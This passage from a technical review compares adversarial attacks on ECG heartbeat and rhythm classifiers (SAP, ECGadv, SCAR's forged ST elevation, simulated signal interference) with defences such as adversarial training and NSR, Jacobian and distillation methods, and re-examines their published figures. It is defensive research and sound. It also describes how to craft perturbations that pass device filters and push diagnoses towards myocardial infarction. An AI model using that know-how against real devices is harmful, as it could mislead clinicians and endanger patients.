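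A second version of the attack simulates interference with a live measurement, for example by an electromagnetic signal near the patient. Here the attacker doesn't know exactly when the recording starts, can't tailor the perturbation to a heartbeat that hasn't happened yet, and must get past the device's filters. Chen and colleagues therefore optimised each perturbation over many random time shifts and removed the frequencies that ECG devices commonly filter out, below 0.05 Hz and at 50 or 60 Hz. They made each perturbation from one recording and tested it on 100 others from the same class, at 200 random shifts. Success rates were between 97% and 100%.

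Those tests used a 30-second perturbation. As the duration fell towards 5 seconds, success dropped sharply for most pairs of labels, but not when the target was "other rhythm", a broad class that is easy to reach. The whole experiment was a simulation because Chen and colleagues had no patient simulator to inject real signals, and the cardiologists did not read any ECGs from this version. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) describes a physical attack with much shorter perturbations, about one heartbeat long. They are designed to work on any beat and to stay within the frequencies that the device's filter lets through.

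### Low frequencies do the most damage

Smooth perturbations are mostly low-frequency, so the success of SAP and ECGadv suggests that classifiers are sensitive to slow changes. *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models*, Tiwari's 2026 master's thesis from the University of Texas at Arlington, tested this directly. Tiwari attacked classifiers of MIT-BIH heartbeats with FGSM and PGD, and then with versions restricted to certain frequency bands. Perturbations between 0 and 5 Hz lowered performance most steeply. Two other methods, a learned choice of which frequencies to attack and an analysis of the gradients, pointed to the same range.

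Tiwari also found that protecting the 5 to 20 Hz band, which contains much of the QRS complex, made the ECG models significantly more robust. This is consistent with the first finding if both bands matter and the lower one matters more. The attacks harmed rare classes disproportionately, so an average over all beats can hide the worst failures.

The low-frequency result makes filtering a poor defense for ECGs, because a filter that removed everything below 5 Hz would also remove much of the heartbeat. A heart that beats 60 times a minute repeats at 1 Hz, and the P and T waves are slow compared with the QRS complex. The result is also evidence against the idea that adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency jitter. PGD adds jitter unless it is constrained to avoid it, but the networks are more sensitive to low-frequency changes.

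### SCAR: changes meant to be seen

*SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) drops the requirement that the change be invisible. Jia and Liao argue that a cardiologist will dismiss tiny, jittery perturbations as artefacts, and that when a human reviews the diagnosis, an attack has to fool both the network and the human. The ECGadv results partly support them, since the cardiologists in that study attributed the changes to noise and gave the right diagnosis. But Jia and Liao's description of small perturbations as jittery fits ordinary PGD better than SAP.

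SCAR computes one universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every recording. Jia and Liao say that a limit of 0.01 mV is too tight for this, because heartbeats differ so much between people. They allow up to 0.1 mV in the limb leads and the chest lead V1, and up to 0.2 mV in chest leads V2 to V6. The attack repeats four steps over the training data:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the shared pattern.
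2. It removes frequencies above 15 Hz from the gradient and smooths it over about 50 milliseconds.
3. It moves the pattern a fixed distance in that direction.
4. It clips the pattern to the limit for each lead.

Jia and Liao compared this with DeepFool, an older attack that pushes signals across the nearest decision boundary. They gave DeepFool the same limits but applied the filtering only after it finished. They built each attack's pattern using a convolutional network trained on PTB-XL.

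| Tested on | DeepFool, filtered afterwards | SCAR |
|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, the network attacked | 80.3% | 82.5% |
| PTB-XL, a residual network | 16.6% | 58.1% |
| PTB-XL, a convolutional-transformer hybrid | 34.8% | 31.0% |
| CPSC2018, convolutional network | 25.3% | 29.2% |
| Chapman-Shaoxing, convolutional network | 31.1% | 35.4% |

The figures are the share of recordings on which the attack succeeded. Filtering during the search made little difference except on the residual network, where it more than tripled the success rate. A pattern made on one network worked on another only sometimes, and the success rate on the two other datasets was around a third. An attacker without access to the target model would succeed much less often than the headline rate of 82%.

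The attack did not target a specific wrong diagnosis, but 90.2% of its successes were classified as myocardial infarction (heart attack). The pattern raises the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave, and ST elevation is a classic sign of an infarction. Doctors commonly look for an elevation of at least 0.1 mV in most leads and around 0.2 mV in V2 and V3. SCAR's limits allow almost exactly these amounts.

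This makes it doubtful that SCAR produces adversarial examples in the usual sense. If the altered trace shows ST elevation, a network that reports an infarction has classified the trace correctly, even though the patient hasn't had one, and a careful cardiologist might make the same diagnosis. SCAR is then closer to forging a record than to exploiting a flaw in the classifier. Jia and Liao also use the word "forgery" and see the overlap as a weakness that networks and doctors share. They report that cardiologists found changes below 0.2 mV consistent with plausible disease, but give neither the number of cardiologists nor any scores, so the claim that SCAR would fool a clinician is much less well supported than Han and colleagues' and Chen and colleagues' findings.

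### Training against one attack and testing with the other

Jia and Liao also retrained the network on attacked recordings. The standard network scored 4.1% under PGD, though they do not state the budget for this test. Training on PGD examples raised the score against SCAR to 90.2%, but a network trained on SCAR examples scored 2.98% against PGD, no better than the standard network.

The one-way protection makes sense because SCAR adds the same pattern every time, so a network can learn to ignore that pattern and stay sensitive to everything else. PGD computes a new perturbation for each recording at each stage of training, so the network has to become less sensitive in many directions at once, including those that SCAR uses. The result is still striking if the PGD examples stayed near 0.01 mV, the size Jia and Liao use in their illustrations, because SCAR's changes are 10 to 20 times as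 large.

The third option, training on both, also scored 90.2% against SCAR, with a clean accuracy of 71.2%. Jia and Liao recommend it because it kept more clean accuracy than PGD training alone. They also say the SCAR examples taught the network to tell real disease from forgery, but the identical scores against SCAR provide no evidence of that.

The 90.2% is probably either the share of answers that the attack failed to change or the share of initially correct answers that stayed correct. It is unlikely to be accuracy on attacked recordings, because the network classifies only 71.2% of clean recordings correctly. In the second case, accuracy under SCAR would be about 0.712 × 0.902, or 64%. It is also unclear whether Jia and Liao computed a new pattern against each retrained network or reused the old one. Reusing it would make the defence look stronger than it is.

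A more worrying possibility is that the retrained network resists fake ST elevation by relying less on any ST elevation. It would then do well against SCAR but miss real heart attacks. Jia and Liao report overall clean accuracy but not the share of real heart attacks that each retrained network detects, which would show whether this happened.

### Whether the change has to be invisible

Researchers keep perturbations invisible for two reasons. A change that nobody can see probably leaves the correct diagnosis as it was, so the network should give the same answer. It also escapes notice, but that matters only if someone looks at the trace, and Han and colleagues point out that consumer devices may soon run millions of tests a week, far too many for clinicians to read.

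If no one looks at the ECG, an attacker could make much larger changes or swap in someone else's recording. Chen and colleagues respond that heartbeats are nearly as individual as fingerprints, so a system could catch a swap by comparing the new ECG with the patient's earlier ones. Subtle perturbations still have an advantage here because they leave that identity largely intact and so get past the automatic check. Han and colleagues propose a more direct safeguard, a guarantee that nobody has tampered with the data between the sensor and the analysis. That would stop both swaps and perturbations made after the device has recorded the signal, but not interference with the measurement itself.

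For a device that works unsupervised, the better limit is that a competent reader would still make the same diagnosis. A slow 0.1 mV drift of the whole trace would meet this limit even though anyone can see it, but a 0.1 mV shift confined to the ST segment might change the diagnosis. An L-infinity budget treats these two changes as equal. That is tolerable at 0.01 mV, where neither is likely to alter the diagnosis, but misleading at SCAR's limits. A fair test at larger budgets needs either clinicians to read a sample of the altered ECGs or rules about which parts of the heartbeat the attack may change.

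Neither option works well for diagnoses that clinicians can't make from an ECG. The review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* lists several that networks now attempt, including a weakly pumping heart, high blood pressure in the lungs and the risk of death. The correct answer comes from an ultrasound scan or from what later happens to the patient, so altering the ECG cannot change it. But if a network's answer changes, a clinician reading the ECG can't tell whether the perturbation fooled the network or erased the faint sign it was using. Cardiologists may learn to see some of these signs. Scientific American describes work by Obermeyer's team in which one network predicts a patient's risk and a second turns the prediction into a visible feature of an ordinary ECG.

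Invisible changes to an ECG can also affect a classifier's diagnosis without an attacker. *ECGGuard* (2026) deals with watermarks, faint patterns deliberately embedded in an ECG. Earlier watermarking studies typically judged safety by how little the waveform changed. *ECGGuard* argues that this is not enough, because classifiers often rely on different features from cardiologists and a watermark is itself a structured perturbation. It calls for developers to limit the effect on diagnosis while training the watermark, then measure that effect for each class on patients the classifier has not seen.

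## Training methods compared at increasing budgets

Ma and Liang used the undefended networks, whose accuracy 100-PGD had reduced to zero, as the baseline for a larger comparison. They retrained the same networks with three defences and attacked every version at the same budgets. The work dates from 2021 and was revised in 2022, and attacks and defences have changed since. It is still useful because its tables give each network's accuracy at each budget, so readers can check the conclusions.

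Ma and Liang kept the structure of three networks fixed and changed the loss that training minimises. Two of the networks classify MIT-BIH beats: the convolutional network from the earlier curve and a simpler multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The third is the convolutional network for CPSC2018 recordings.

### Cross-entropy and adversarial training

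A network computes one score z per diagnosis and converts the scores into probabilities. If p is the probability it gives to the true diagnosis y, the standard cross-entropy loss is

L_CE = −log p.

The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. Standard training computes this loss only on the signal as recorded, so nothing in it discourages steep slopes around that signal.

Adversarial training adds an attacked copy of each training signal, x_ε, which keeps the original label:

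L_adv = ½ L_CE(x, y) + ½ L_CE(x_ε, y).

The network's weights change throughout training, so the adversarial copies must be regenerated each time. Ma and Liang used 10 PGD steps per copy on MIT-BIH and 20 on CPSC2018. Training on CPSC2018 did not converge at first, so they trained on clean recordings for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and then raised the budget linearly until epoch 70. With a final budget of 0.01, perturbations could reach 0.005 at epoch 40.

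*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still uses this half-and-half loss, with 20-step PGD and a separate model trained for each of two budgets, 0.1 and 0.2. Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked examples alone. Including clean examples probably protects clean accuracy but makes the model somewhat less robust.

### Two penalties on steep slopes

The other two defences penalise large slopes instead of generating attacks, because small slopes make gradient attacks less effective.

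Jacobian regularisation penalises the slope of every diagnosis score with respect to every sample of the signal. For one signal, the loss is

L_Jacobian = L_CE + λ √( Σₖ Σₜ (∂zₖ/∂xₜ)² ),

where k runs over the diagnoses, t runs over the samples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On the long CPSC2018 recordings the original formula caused numerical errors, so Ma and Liang divided the penalty by the number of diagnoses and the number of signals in each training batch. The best λ was 0.7 on MIT-BIH and 24 on CPSC2018, but the two values are on different scales.

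Noise-to-signal-ratio (NSR) regularisation is Ma and Liang's own method. It starts from the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Near a signal x, the score for the true diagnosis is

z_y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

with slopes w and a constant b. If the perturbation δ is small enough to leave the slopes nearly unchanged, it shifts the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Ma and Liang call this shift the noise and the original score the signal. No sample can change by more than ε, so

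|w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ| ≤ |w₁||δ₁| + … + |wₙ||δₙ| ≤ ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

Dividing by the score gives the bound:

NSR ≤ ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) / |z_y| = R.

A sign step, as in FGSM, reaches this bound exactly as long as the slopes stay constant. Suppose the absolute slopes add up to 20 and the score is 1. An attacker can then remove a fifth of the score with a budget of 0.01 and all of it with a budget of 0.05.

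The complete loss is

L_NSR = (z_y − 1)² + Σ zᵢ² + Σ max(0, 1 − z_y + zᵢ) + β log(R + 1),

where both sums run over the wrong diagnoses. The first two terms pull the true score towards 1 and the others towards 0. The third penalises any wrong score that comes within 1 of the true one, and β sets the strength of the NSR penalty. Ma and Liang set ε to 1 inside R, because the signals have a maximum amplitude of 1. For a training signal that the network gets wrong, only (z_y − 1)² applies.

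NSR training both replaces cross-entropy and adds a penalty, and either change could affect the result. Ma and Liang (2020) also tested networks trained on the other loss terms alone in *Improve Robustness of DNN for ECG Signal Classification*, a workshop paper on the MIT-BIH beats. The full loss generally did better, so the penalty itself helps.

The two penalties measure slopes differently, which matters under an L-infinity budget. For a beat of 187 samples, a network with a single slope of 1 and a network with 187 slopes of 0.073 have the same root of summed squares, so the Jacobian penalty is the same for both. But with a budget of 0.01, an attacker can shift the first network's score by 0.01 and the second's by 0.137. The sum in R reflects this difference. However, R covers only the score for the true diagnosis, so it does not stop a wrong score from rising steeply and overtaking it,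 which causes an error. The Jacobian penalty covers the wrong scores too.

Neither penalty yields a certificate, because both use the slopes at the clean signal and an attacker can move the signal to a point where the slopes differ.

### Settings and training time

Each method has one number to set (λ, β or the training budget). Ma and Liang trained a network for each of several values and chose the best on validation data separate from the training and test data.

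On one graphics processor, training a standard CPSC2018 network took about 2 hours. Adversarial and NSR training each took 12 hours, and Jacobian regularisation took 24. Adversarial training with 100 PGD steps would have taken 60 hours per network, or 660 hours for all eleven training budgets, which was more computing time than the researchers had. They also argue that training and testing with identical attack settings would be cheating. That argument is less convincing because a real defender can train against the strongest attack available. The researchers tested the adversarially trained networks against a 100-step attack after training them with only 10 or 20 steps.

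### Results on single heartbeats

This table gives the accuracy of the MIT-BIH convolutional network under 100-PGD, in per cent.

| Training | Clean | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.83 | 76.34 | 17.71 | 1.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, at 0.1 | 91.17 | 89.96 | 86.47 | 82.69 | 64.74 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Adversarial, at 0.2 | 91.91 | 74.36 | 65.09 | 58.69 | 45.75 | 6.03 | 0.40 |
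| Adversarial, at 0.3 | 93.23 | 82.22 | 33.03 | 14.49 | 13.48 | 2.58 | 0.40 |
| Jacobian, λ = 0.7 | 88.53 | 86.17 | 81.15 | 74.52 | 50.11 | 2.20 | 0.00 |
| NSR, β = 0.3 | 93.33 | 90.58 | 88.75 | 86.00 | 72.36 | 38.99 | 22.02 |

The NSR network has the highest accuracy at every budget above zero. Its accuracy falls to 50% at a budget of about 0.17, estimated by linear interpolation, which is nearly nine times the 0.019 for the undefended network. At a budget of 0.3, its accuracy is 22%, which is close to chance.

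The methods rank in the same order on the MLP at a budget of 0.1: 73.43% for NSR, 57.07% for adversarial training at 0.1, 38.48% for Jacobian regularisation and zero for standard training.

These budgets are slightly larger in millivolts than they look. Kachuee, Fazeli and Sarrafzadeh (2018), who prepared the beats and designed the convolutional network in *ECG Heartbeat Classification*, scaled each 10-second stretch of signal so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest 1. A budget of 0.01 is therefore 1% of the range from trough to peak. For a trace that peaks at 1 mV and dips to −0.3 mV, this budget is 0.013 mV.

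Adversarial training worked poorly at larger training budgets. Under attack at a budget of 0.05, the network trained at 0.3 kept 14% accuracy, while the one trained at 0.1 kept 83%. True robust accuracy never rises with the attack budget, so the network trained at 0.3 can keep at most 14% at 0.3, and its training evidently failed. In Ma and Liang's workshop paper, the convolutional networks trained at 0.2 and 0.3 beat NSR close to their own training budgets when the attack had 20 steps. With 100 steps, they were behind NSR at every budget, probably because they had learned to resist little other than short attacks.

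Ma and Liang concluded that an adversarially trained network is robust only around the budget used in training. But true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget also allows every smaller perturbation. The pattern is more likely due to weak attacks in training and perhaps in testing.

### Results on whole recordings

The CPSC2018 networks were far more fragile, so Ma and Liang tested them at smaller budgets. The figures are again percentage accuracy under 100-PGD.

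| Training | Clean | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.56 | 63.33 | 27.33 | 8.89 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, at 0.005 | 83.78 | 82.44 | 77.11 | 71.56 | 50.22 | 7.78 | 1.33 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, at 0.01 | 82.67 | 82.00 | 79.33 | 75.56 | 63.56 | 22.44 | 6.89 | 0.89 |
| Adversarial, at 0.05 | 73.11 | 69.78 | 65.33 | 61.78 | 57.33 | 47.33 | 39.56 | 19.33 |
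| Adversarial, at 0.1 | 62.89 | 59.33 | 57.56 | 52.89 | 50.67 | 44.00 | 42.89 | 32.00 |
| Jacobian, λ = 24 | 82.22 | 80.44 | 77.56 | 75.78 | 67.33 | 37.56 | 19.56 | 2.00 |
| NSR, β = 1.0 | 83.33 | 82.00 | 79.56 | 77.33 | 67.33 | 30.22 | 14.89 | 3.56 |

At a budget of 0.01, the undefended network classified 2 of the 450 test recordings correctly, and the NSR network classified 303 correctly. The budget at which accuracy falls to 50% rose from about 0.0017 to 0.019, an elevenfold gain close to that on single beats. But because the undefended network's threshold was so low, an attacker who can change each sample by 0.02 mV on a lead that peaks at 1 mV can still reduce the defended network's accuracy to about 50%.

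With 450 recordings, sampling error alone is about ±4 percentage points at these accuracies. At a budget of 0.01, the gap between any defence and standard training is far larger than that, but the gaps among NSR, Jacobian regularisation and adversarial training mostly are not. NSR and Jacobian regularisation tie exactly, and adversarial training is 17 recordings behind them.

In Ma and Liang's table, mild adversarial training at a budget of 0.005 raised accuracy under attacks of the same budget from 8.89% to 71.56%, although the benefit was gone by 0.05. This contradicts their statement that training at 0.005 has almost no effect on robustness.

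### Whether robustness cost clean accuracy

On the MIT-BIH beats, every defence lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy. The loss was 0.5 points with NSR, 2.7 with adversarial training at 0.1 and 5.3 with Jacobian regularisation. The 0.5-point loss could be due to chance. *ECG beat classification using machine learning and pre-trained convolutional neural networks* (2022) lists only 162 fusion beats in this test set, which Ma and Liang balanced by repeating beats from the rarer classes. Those 162 beats therefore determine a fifth of the accuracy, which makes the sampling error at least one point.

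Clean accuracy on CPSC2018 went up instead. The standard network classified 358 of the 450 recordings correctly, the NSR network 375 and the network trained at 0.005 377. Ma and Liang take this as a sign that robustness and accuracy need not conflict. Each gain is within sampling error, and all the networks were tested on the same 450 recordings, so the agreement among the defences is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, the mild defences did not visibly reduce clean accuracy here. A plausible reason is that 5,905 training recordings are few for such a long input, and a penalty or extra attacked copies can keep a network from fitting accidental detail.

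Stronger adversarial training lowered clean accuracy to 73% with a training budget of 0.05 and 63% with 0.1. Ma and Liang suggest that a large perturbation changes a training signal so much that its label becomes wrong, so the network learns from incorrect labels. This could happen in some CPSC2018 classes. Doctors commonly treat ST depression of 0.05 mV as abnormal, so a perturbation of that size on a 1 mV lead could create or erase the finding. But it could hardly make a bundle branch block, with its broad QRS complexes, look like a normal heartbeat. Some of the lost accuracy probably has another cause, such as a network too small to fit both the clean and the attacked signals.

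Newer results from PTB-XL are also mixed. *CPR* trained a residual network on SAP examples. Its clean F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive answers that are correct, was 0.795, against 0.796 with standard training. SAP training raised the score under attack from 0.532 to 0.712, but training and testing used the same kind of attack, which favours the defence. In *SCAR*, also by Jia and Liao, PGD training did reduce clean accuracy, perhaps because it has to protect against rough perturbations as well as smooth ones.

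### One score for a whole curve

To choose settings and compare methods, Ma and Liang reduced each curve to a single number:

ACC_robust = √(clean accuracy × AUC).

AUC here is the average accuracy between a budget of zero and the largest budget counted, ε_max, calculated as the area under the curve of accuracy against budget divided by ε_max. It is unrelated to AUROC. A network whose accuracy stays at 80% throughout this range has an ACC_robust of 80%.

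The standard MLP shows how the calculation works. Its accuracy on MIT-BIH beats is 92.16% clean, 69.74% at 0.01, 18.65% at 0.03, 1.86% at 0.05 and zero at 0.1. The averages across the four intervals are 80.95, 44.20, 10.26 and 0.93, and the intervals take up 10%, 20%, 20% and 50% of the range. The AUC is therefore

0.1 × 80.95 + 0.2 × 44.20 + 0.2 × 10.26 + 0.5 × 0.93 ≈ 19.45%,

and

ACC_robust = √(0.9216 × 0.1945) ≈ 42.3%.

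That agrees with the published score. The other published scores under 100-PGD are as follows.

| Network | NSR | Adversarial | Jacobian | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH, MLP | 85.60% | 80.74% | 76.55% | 42.34% |
| MIT-BIH, convolutional | 88.64% | 85.66% | 79.94% | 43.57% |
| CPSC2018, convolutional | 79.67% | 78.74% | 78.56% | 41.37% |

The score counts clean accuracy twice, once on its own and once as the start of the curve. It weights all budgets up to ε_max equally and gives larger ones no weight, so the choice of ε_max can determine which training method scores highest. Ma and Liang set ε_max to 0.1 for MIT-BIH and 0.01 for CPSC2018.

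Recalculating the CPSC2018 scores from the published accuracies, with larger values of ε_max, changes the order.

| Training | Up to 0.01 | Up to 0.03 | Up to 0.05 | Up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSR, β = 1.0 | 79.7% | 69.5% | 60.4% | 47.0% |
| Jacobian, λ = 24 | 78.6% | 70.2% | 62.4% | 48.9% |
| Adversarial, at 0.01 | 78.7% | 66.6% | 56.1% | 41.6% |
| Adversarial, at 0.05 | 68.0% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 54.2% |
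| Adversarial, at 0.1 | 58.7% | 56.0% | 54.5% | 51.6% |

NSR scores highest over budgets up to 0.01, by a narrow margin. Jacobian regularisation scores highest over budgets up to 0.03 and up to 0.05, and adversarial training at 0.05 scores highest over budgets up to 0.1. NSR beats the adversarially trained network by almost 12 points over the shortest range and trails it by 7 over the longest. The scores for the wider ranges are approximate because only three measured budgets lie above 0.01. They also depend on the attack, because SAP does more damage than 100-PGD to the network trained at 0.05, enough to put it behind NSR.

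On the MIT-BIH beats, the network trained with NSR leads at every nonzero attack budget, with no such reversal. It therefore ranks first over any range that gives those budgets real weight.

The two values of ε_max also follow different standards, since beats are hardly recognisable at the MIT-BIH limit, while the noise is merely noticeable at the CPSC2018 limit. Under the MIT-BIH standard, the CPSC2018 limit might well have been higher, and NSR might not have ranked first. A deployed system has no natural ε_max, so any limit is a guess about what an attacker can do. Someone worried about attacks of 0.05 mV should compare accuracies at that size instead of summary scores.

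Combined scores can hide losses even over a fixed range. In image classification, *Active machine learning approach to adversarial training improves trade-off* reports that, in one case, a new training method improved a combined measure of accuracy and robustness while accuracy under PGD fell by less than half a per cent. The trade-off may be worthwhile, but readers need both numbers to judge it.

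### What newer comparisons add

Recent ECG papers have not settled which defence works best at each budget. *CPR* plots F1 against SAP budgets from 0 to 0.1, but only for its own method and an undefended network. Jia and Liao compare three kinds of adversarial training without varying the budget.

The clearest recent parallel is a study of handwritten digits, Johnson and Rim's *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026). They penalise a network's response along a few sensitive directions, which they read off from the units that are active for each input. The penalty takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. They measure budgets as a share of the image's L2 norm, so their numbers are not comparable with Ma and Liang's. Up to a budget of 0.012, their networks were as robust as networks trained with 40-step PGD, and up to 0.02 they matched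 3-step training. Beyond those budgets, adversarial training was better. Johnson and Rim attribute this to their method describing the network only close to the original input.

CPSC2018 follows the same pattern. At a budget of 0.01, the two slope penalties beat adversarial training at 0.05 by 10 points, and at 0.03 they trail it by 10 to 17. MIT-BIH is the exception, with a slope penalty ahead even at 0.2 and 0.3. That result is somewhat suspect, because Johnson and Rim note that adversarial training has consistently held up against attacks tailored to the defence, while many other defences have not.

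### How much the settings matter

Ma and Liang's validation set for CPSC2018 had 45 recordings, five per diagnosis, so each recording counted for 2.2 percentage points of accuracy. With β at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the NSR networks classified 33, 42 and 30 clean validation recordings correctly, and their ACC_robust was 69.9%, 89.0% and 64.4%. It is hard to see why β = 1.0 should do so much better than the values on either side, and choosing the highest of several noisy scores tends to pick a lucky one. On the test set, the chosen network's ACC_robust was 79.7%, nine points lower, while the chosen adversarially trained network's fell by less than one point, so the NSR network's lead shrank from nine points to one.

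The results also depend on the rule for choosing λ. Ma and Liang (2020), in *Enhance CNN Robustness Against Noises for Classification of 12-Lead ECG*, reported the same comparison a year earlier, apparently with the same trained networks except for the Jacobian one. They chose the largest λ that did not reduce clean performance on the validation set, which gave 44 instead of 24. The network with λ = 44 had 80% clean accuracy, two points lower than with λ = 24, but it kept 45% accuracy at a budget of 0.03, compared with 38% for λ = 24 and 30% for NSR.

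They also tested a network with λ = 54. Its clean accuracy on the test set was 78%, below the 80% they considered acceptable. But its ACC_robust up to a budget of 0.1 works out at about 54%, the same as adversarial training at 0.05, and its clean accuracy is five points higher. It may have been the best option for someone expecting larger attacks.

The NSR results also vary widely on MIT-BIH, which has too many validation beats (17,511) for sampling error to explain the variation. The table gives percentage accuracy on these beats at a budget of 0.1.

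| β | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 68.1 | 58.4 | 73.7 | 53.0 | 60.2 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 57.1 |
| MLP | 42.1 | 67.4 | 48.0 | 73.3 | 59.3 | 50.2 | 39.9 | 59.2 |

Accuracy jumps up and down along each row, and a β value that is good for one network is often bad for the other. If β controlled robustness, accuracy would rise or fall fairly smoothly. The most likely cause of the jumps is chance in training, such as the random initial weights. The workshop paper's results are consistent with this. With β = 0.5 and a budget of 0.1, its convolutional network kept more than 71% accuracy on the test beats, while the later convolutional network kept 60.2% on the validation beats.

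The eight convolutional NSR networks in the table average 86.6% ACC_robust on the validation beats, and adversarial training at 0.1 scored 86.3%. A typical NSR network therefore seems about as robust as an adversarially trained one, and the published three-point lead comes from picking the best run. NSR's advantage over Jacobian regularisation is better supported for this network, because the worst of the eight NSR networks scored 83.1% and the best of eleven Jacobian networks scored 80.6%. Training each setting several times with different random seeds would show how large these differences are.

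### Patients on both sides of the split

The MIT-BIH figures have another weakness. Heartbeats from one person look very much alike, so a fair test uses people whose beats the network has never seen. *ECG beat classification using machine learning and pre-trained convolutional neural networks* reports that its training and test sets contain different people, but the class counts make that very unlikely.

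*ECG Heartbeat classification using deep transfer learning with Convolutional Neural Network* (2022) lists the number of beats of each type in the whole database, which readers can compare with the counts for the test set.

| Beat type | Whole database | Test set | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and related | 90,631 | 18,118 | 20.0% |
| Premature, from above the ventricles | 2,781 | 556 | 20.0% |
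| From the ventricles | 7,236 | 1,448 | 20.0% |
| Fusion | 803 | 162 | 20.2% |
| Paced or unclassifiable | 8,043 | 1,608 | 20.0% |

Randomly drawing beats within each class would produce these shares, but splitting them by patient almost certainly would not, because a few patients supply most of the rare beats. A set of about ten people would contain far more than a fifth of some beat types and far less of others. Kachuee and colleagues, who prepared the beats, do not mention separating patients. Ma and Liang used the published split and set aside a fifth of its training beats for validation, so the same people probably appear in the training, validation and test sets.

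All the methods benefit from this overlap, so it may not change their ranking, but it makes the absolute figures optimistic. A defence that makes the network less sensitive to small changes around the training beats will also protect test beats that are nearly identical to them, so its 88.75% at a budget of 0.03 may not carry over to a new patient. The overlap could also explain part of the large gap in robustness between the MIT-BIH and CPSC2018 networks. An established alternative split uses 22 MIT-BIH recordings for training and 22 others for testing, and leaves out four. Repeating the comparison on that split would show how much of the robustness holds for patients the network has not seen.

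## Other defences tested on ECG classifiers

Ma and Liang kept each network's design and changed its loss. Other researchers have changed the training labels, the architecture, the number of networks or where training happens. Nearly all of these defences also train on attacked signals in some form, so each should be compared with plain adversarial training to see how much it adds.

### Softer labels: adversarial distillation

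An ordinary training label marks a recording of AF as 100% AF and 0% everything else. Distillation replaces this label with the probabilities from an earlier network, perhaps 87% AF, 12% other rhythm and 1% noise. These soft labels show which diagnoses resemble each other. In defensive distillation, a second network with the same structure as the first is trained from scratch to reproduce the soft labels.

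A number called the temperature, T, controls how soft the labels are. The network turns its scores z into probabilities with

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T).

Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of T = 1, and 51%, 31% and 19% at T = 4. Shao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*, point out that a higher temperature also shrinks the slopes of the probabilities, which should make gradient attacks harder. But PGD does not use the size of the slopes. Shao and colleagues used T = 1 by default, so any benefit in their main results came from the soft labels and the attacked training signals.

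Their method, adversarial distillation training, has three steps:

1. Train a first network on ordinary labels, giving equal weight to the original recordings and to copies attacked with SAP.
2. Replace every label with the first network's probabilities.
3. Train a second network on these soft labels, again with equal weight on originals and SAP copies. Only this network goes into use.

Shao and colleagues tested it on the PhysioNet/CinC 2017 data, training five networks for each defence with the same type of 13-layer architecture that Han and colleagues attacked. The perturbation budget was 10. PGD ran for 20 steps, and SAP added 40 smoothing steps. Clean accuracy works out at about 86–87% for every defence. The table gives average accuracy under attack. In the second column, the attacker computed the perturbations on an undefended network and reused them against the defended ones.

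| Training | SAP, made on an undefended network | SAP, made on the tested network | PGD, made on the tested network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.6% | 42.6% | 39.1% |
| Jacobian | 76.8% | 42.2% | 38.1% |
| Distillation alone | 76.8% | 50.8% | 45.8% |
| NSR | 83.6% | 73.4% | 71.0% |
| Adversarial, with SAP | 85.5% | 80.4% | 78.6% |
| Adversarial distillation | 86.3% | 82.7% | 81.2% |

Adding distillation to adversarial training gained about two and a half points. The gain is several times the variation between runs, so it is probably real, but most of the protection comes from the attacked training signals. A variant in which only the first network was trained on attacked signals still scored 76.6% under white-box SAP, 26 points above distillation alone. Some robustness therefore passed to the second network through the soft labels.

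The second column is much less informative because it has no figure for a second undefended network. The network in the first row is the one on which the perturbations were made. A second undefended network might also have scored about 77%, since perturbations often lose some of their effect on a new network.

Jacobian regularisation did nothing in the white-box tests, although it worked well for Ma and Liang. The likely reason is the scale of the signals. Shao and colleagues reused λ = 44, which Ma and Liang had chosen for recordings with a peak of 1. The new recordings were probably in stored units, with peaks of around 1,000. The classifier's slope per unit of input would then be about a thousand times smaller, so the same λ would hardly penalise it.

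### A network that limits how far its scores can move

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2024) built CASLCNet by changing two parts of a standard residual network. (They are a different group from the one behind ECGadv.)

The first change tries to suppress channels (the outputs of the network's learned filters) that attacks over-activate. In an ordinary 18-layer residual network, Chen, Si and colleagues found that attacked signals activated the channels more strongly than clean signals did, and often activated channels that clean signals of the same class rarely used. CASLCNet averages each channel over time and feeds the averages to a small auxiliary classifier, which learns a weight for every combination of channel and diagnosis. The network then multiplies each channel by its weight for one diagnosis, which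 is the true diagnosis during training and the auxiliary classifier's prediction in use. An attacker who fools the auxiliary classifier can therefore make the network emphasise the wrong channels.

The second change replaces the final layers. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, so many small changes can accumulate. The new units instead compute a distance:

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b,

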